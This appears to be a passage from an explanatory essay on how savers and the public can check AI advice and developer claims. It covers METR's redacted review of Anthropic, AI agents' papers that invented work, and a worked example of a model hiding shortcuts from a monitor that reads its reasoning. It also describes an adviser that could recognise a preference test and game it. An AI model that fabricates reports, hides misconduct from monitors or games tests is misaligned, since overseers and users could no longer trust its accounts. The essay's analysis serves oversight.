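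Outsiders often can't check the evaluations either. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) surveys tests of AI on long, realistic tasks. Almost every published test lacked a clear definition of what it measured, a record of human help, public logs, or a report of cost alongside capability.

These difficulties matter most for the most ambitious hopes about AI advice. *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History* describes a future in which governments and citizens all consult trustworthy AI advisers and, if uncontrolled AI progress is dangerous, agree to prevent it. The essay acknowledges that it may be too hard to confirm that such advice is wise, and that many groups will have reason to advertise their AI as truthful. Comparing answers from rival parties' systems, as Shulman proposes, would help expose a bias that only one system has, but not a mistake they share.

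### Outside evaluators

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, has checked what Anthropic tells the public about its own progress. Here the company is the adviser, and the public and its government must decide how far to believe it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff worked on the assessment for eleven weeks, interviewing about fifteen Anthropic employees and studying the company's internal data. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free access to its models.

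METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The estimate took about half a year of one person's work, with exceptional access, and its upper end is still more than double its lower end. Part of the difficulty is that the result depends on which models are compared. The main benchmark measure gave 1.9 for Anthropic's models alone, but 1.4 when METR included other developers' models.

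Readers can't retrace most of this, because Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said the cuts were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That reason is plausible, but a company hiding something embarrassing could give the same one. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were cuts and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. It also said it could freely share its main conclusions about risk.

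The public therefore has to defer to METR instead of Anthropic. This is still an improvement, partly because METR has shown that it will publish criticism, which makes its approval much stronger evidence than if it approved everything. In May, METR (2026) found that an earlier Anthropic risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion, which drew on a staff survey with too few people and poorly framed questions.

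*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report. The public version described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2, which it called more likely too high than too low, though it said exceeding 2 was plausible. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated from its figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The public statement was literally consistent with that number but left readers with a different impression, and a fact-checker who saw only the public report could not have found the difference.

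METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from its models as of July 15 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. The review appeared on November 5, sixteen weeks after that date. A warning this late is of limited use because the company may already have newer models.

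Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing METR's investigation and wants Congress to subpoena the full report. Legislators could then read the evidence without passing it to rival companies. They would also depend less on the goodwill of Anthropic, which chose to offer METR access.

Such investigations are of little use to ordinary users because they don't test whether a chatbot's pension advice is any good. Exams with an answer key, such as Saturn's, can test this across hundreds of answers, but only on questions where the examiners already know what a good answer contains.

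### The adviser's stated reasoning

A chatbot will usually explain its advice if the saver asks, and many models write out their reasoning before they answer. If the text gives an argument, she can check the steps. For example, she can check a list of fees and the arithmetic under it, even if the model actually reached its answer some other way.

An AI model's claim that it compared forty funds is a reason to trust its recommendation only if it did compare them. Of the 135 papers that AI agents wrote for Welleck's test, 114 failed an integrity check, most often because they claimed work that nobody had done or gave numbers that contradicted the recorded evidence. The papers looked like genuine follow-ups, but the examiners could catch the inventions by comparing the text with a record of the work. A saver who sees only the final answer has no such record, though she can ask for the forty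 names and fees and look up a few at random. If ten of the forty entries were invented, checking five at random would find at least one of them about 78 per cent of the time.

Omissions are harder to find than invented facts, because the text contains nothing to look up. A chatbot that couldn't open a fund's latest accounts might recommend the fund anyway without mentioning the problem. The saver can ask which documents it failed to open, but she has to trust its answer again unless the software keeps a log.

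Developers can accidentally make a model's stated reasoning less useful. Suppose a model takes improper shortcuts in 100 of every 1,000 tasks and mentions 80 of them in its reasoning. Its developer then starts to penalise any reasoning that mentions a shortcut, which could lead the model to take fewer shortcuts or just to mention fewer of them. If it now takes 90 and mentions 20, a monitor that reads the reasoning will detect 75 per cent fewer shortcuts. The actual number has fallen by only 10 per cent, and the number of hidden shortcuts has risen from 20 to 70.

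So if the reasoning mentions a problem, the saver should take it seriously, because there was little incentive to make it up. She learns much less from reasoning that mentions no problems. How much less depends on how the developer trained the model, which she usually can't find out.

### What recommendations reveal about preferences

An AI adviser's recommendations can be evidence of its preferences, even if its explanations aren't. In *Choice via AI*, Kops and Tsakas (2026) work out when recommendations alone are enough to reveal those preferences. This is complicated because an AI may misread the list of options, either overlooking some of them or recommending something that isn't on the list.

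In their model, the AI ranks all the options without ties. When the user gives it a list S, it considers a set I(S), which she can't see, and recommends the option in that set that it ranks highest. The model assumes only that adding options to a list never makes the AI stop considering something it considered before:

if S ⊆ T, then I(S) ⊆ I(T).

Suppose the saver asks a chatbot to choose between an active fund and a bond fund, and it picks the active fund. She adds an index fund to the list, and it picks the index fund. The chatbot considered the active fund the first time, so it must also have considered it the second time and preferred the index fund. She can't rank the bond fund yet, because the chatbot may have overlooked it both times. So she offers it the bond fund alone. If the chatbot recommends the bond fund, it does consider that fund and must have passed it over for the active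 fund, so she knows that it ranks the index fund first, the active fund second and the bond fund last.

In general, the AI prefers x to y if it picks y from some list and x from a longer list that contains the first. Kops and Tsakas prove that a set of recommendations fits their model exactly when these comparisons never form a cycle, such as x over y, y over z and z over x. If there is a cycle, misreading can't fully explain the recommendations, and the AI has no consistent preferences to discover.

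The comparisons often leave gaps, so every recommendation might suit the saver even though the AI's full ranking differs from hers. The difference would show only on some later list. The gaps disappear under a stronger assumption, that the AI treats one list as part of another only when it really is. She can then work out how the AI reads each option by presenting it alone, and learn its ranking by presenting options in pairs. For 20 funds, that takes 20 questions about single funds and 190 about pairs. But to confirm the assumption, she would have to try all of the more than one million possible lists.

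An AI can even share her ranking and still recommend the wrong thing. In one of their examples, she and the AI both rank x first, y second and z third, but the AI mistakes x for y, y for z and z for x. Asked to choose between x and y, it treats the options as y and z, so it recommends y. To exclude such cases, the recommendations must satisfy a standard test of rational choice: if the AI ever picks x when y is on the list, it never picks y when x is on the list.

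Real chatbots don't fit the model exactly, since rewording a question can change their answers. An adviser that recognised the test could give the answers she wanted to see. She also has to know her own ranking to compare it with the adviser's, and that ranking is often what she wanted advice about.

She can still use the method on options she can rank. Suppose two funds track the same index and differ only in their fees. She first gives the chatbot a list with just the cheaper fund, and the chatbot recommends it. Then she adds the more expensive fund, which the chatbot's owner sells, and the chatbot switches to that one. According to the model, the chatbot can't have overlooked the cheaper fund, so it prefers the more expensive one. To check that the switch wasn't random, she can repeat the questions in a few new conversations.
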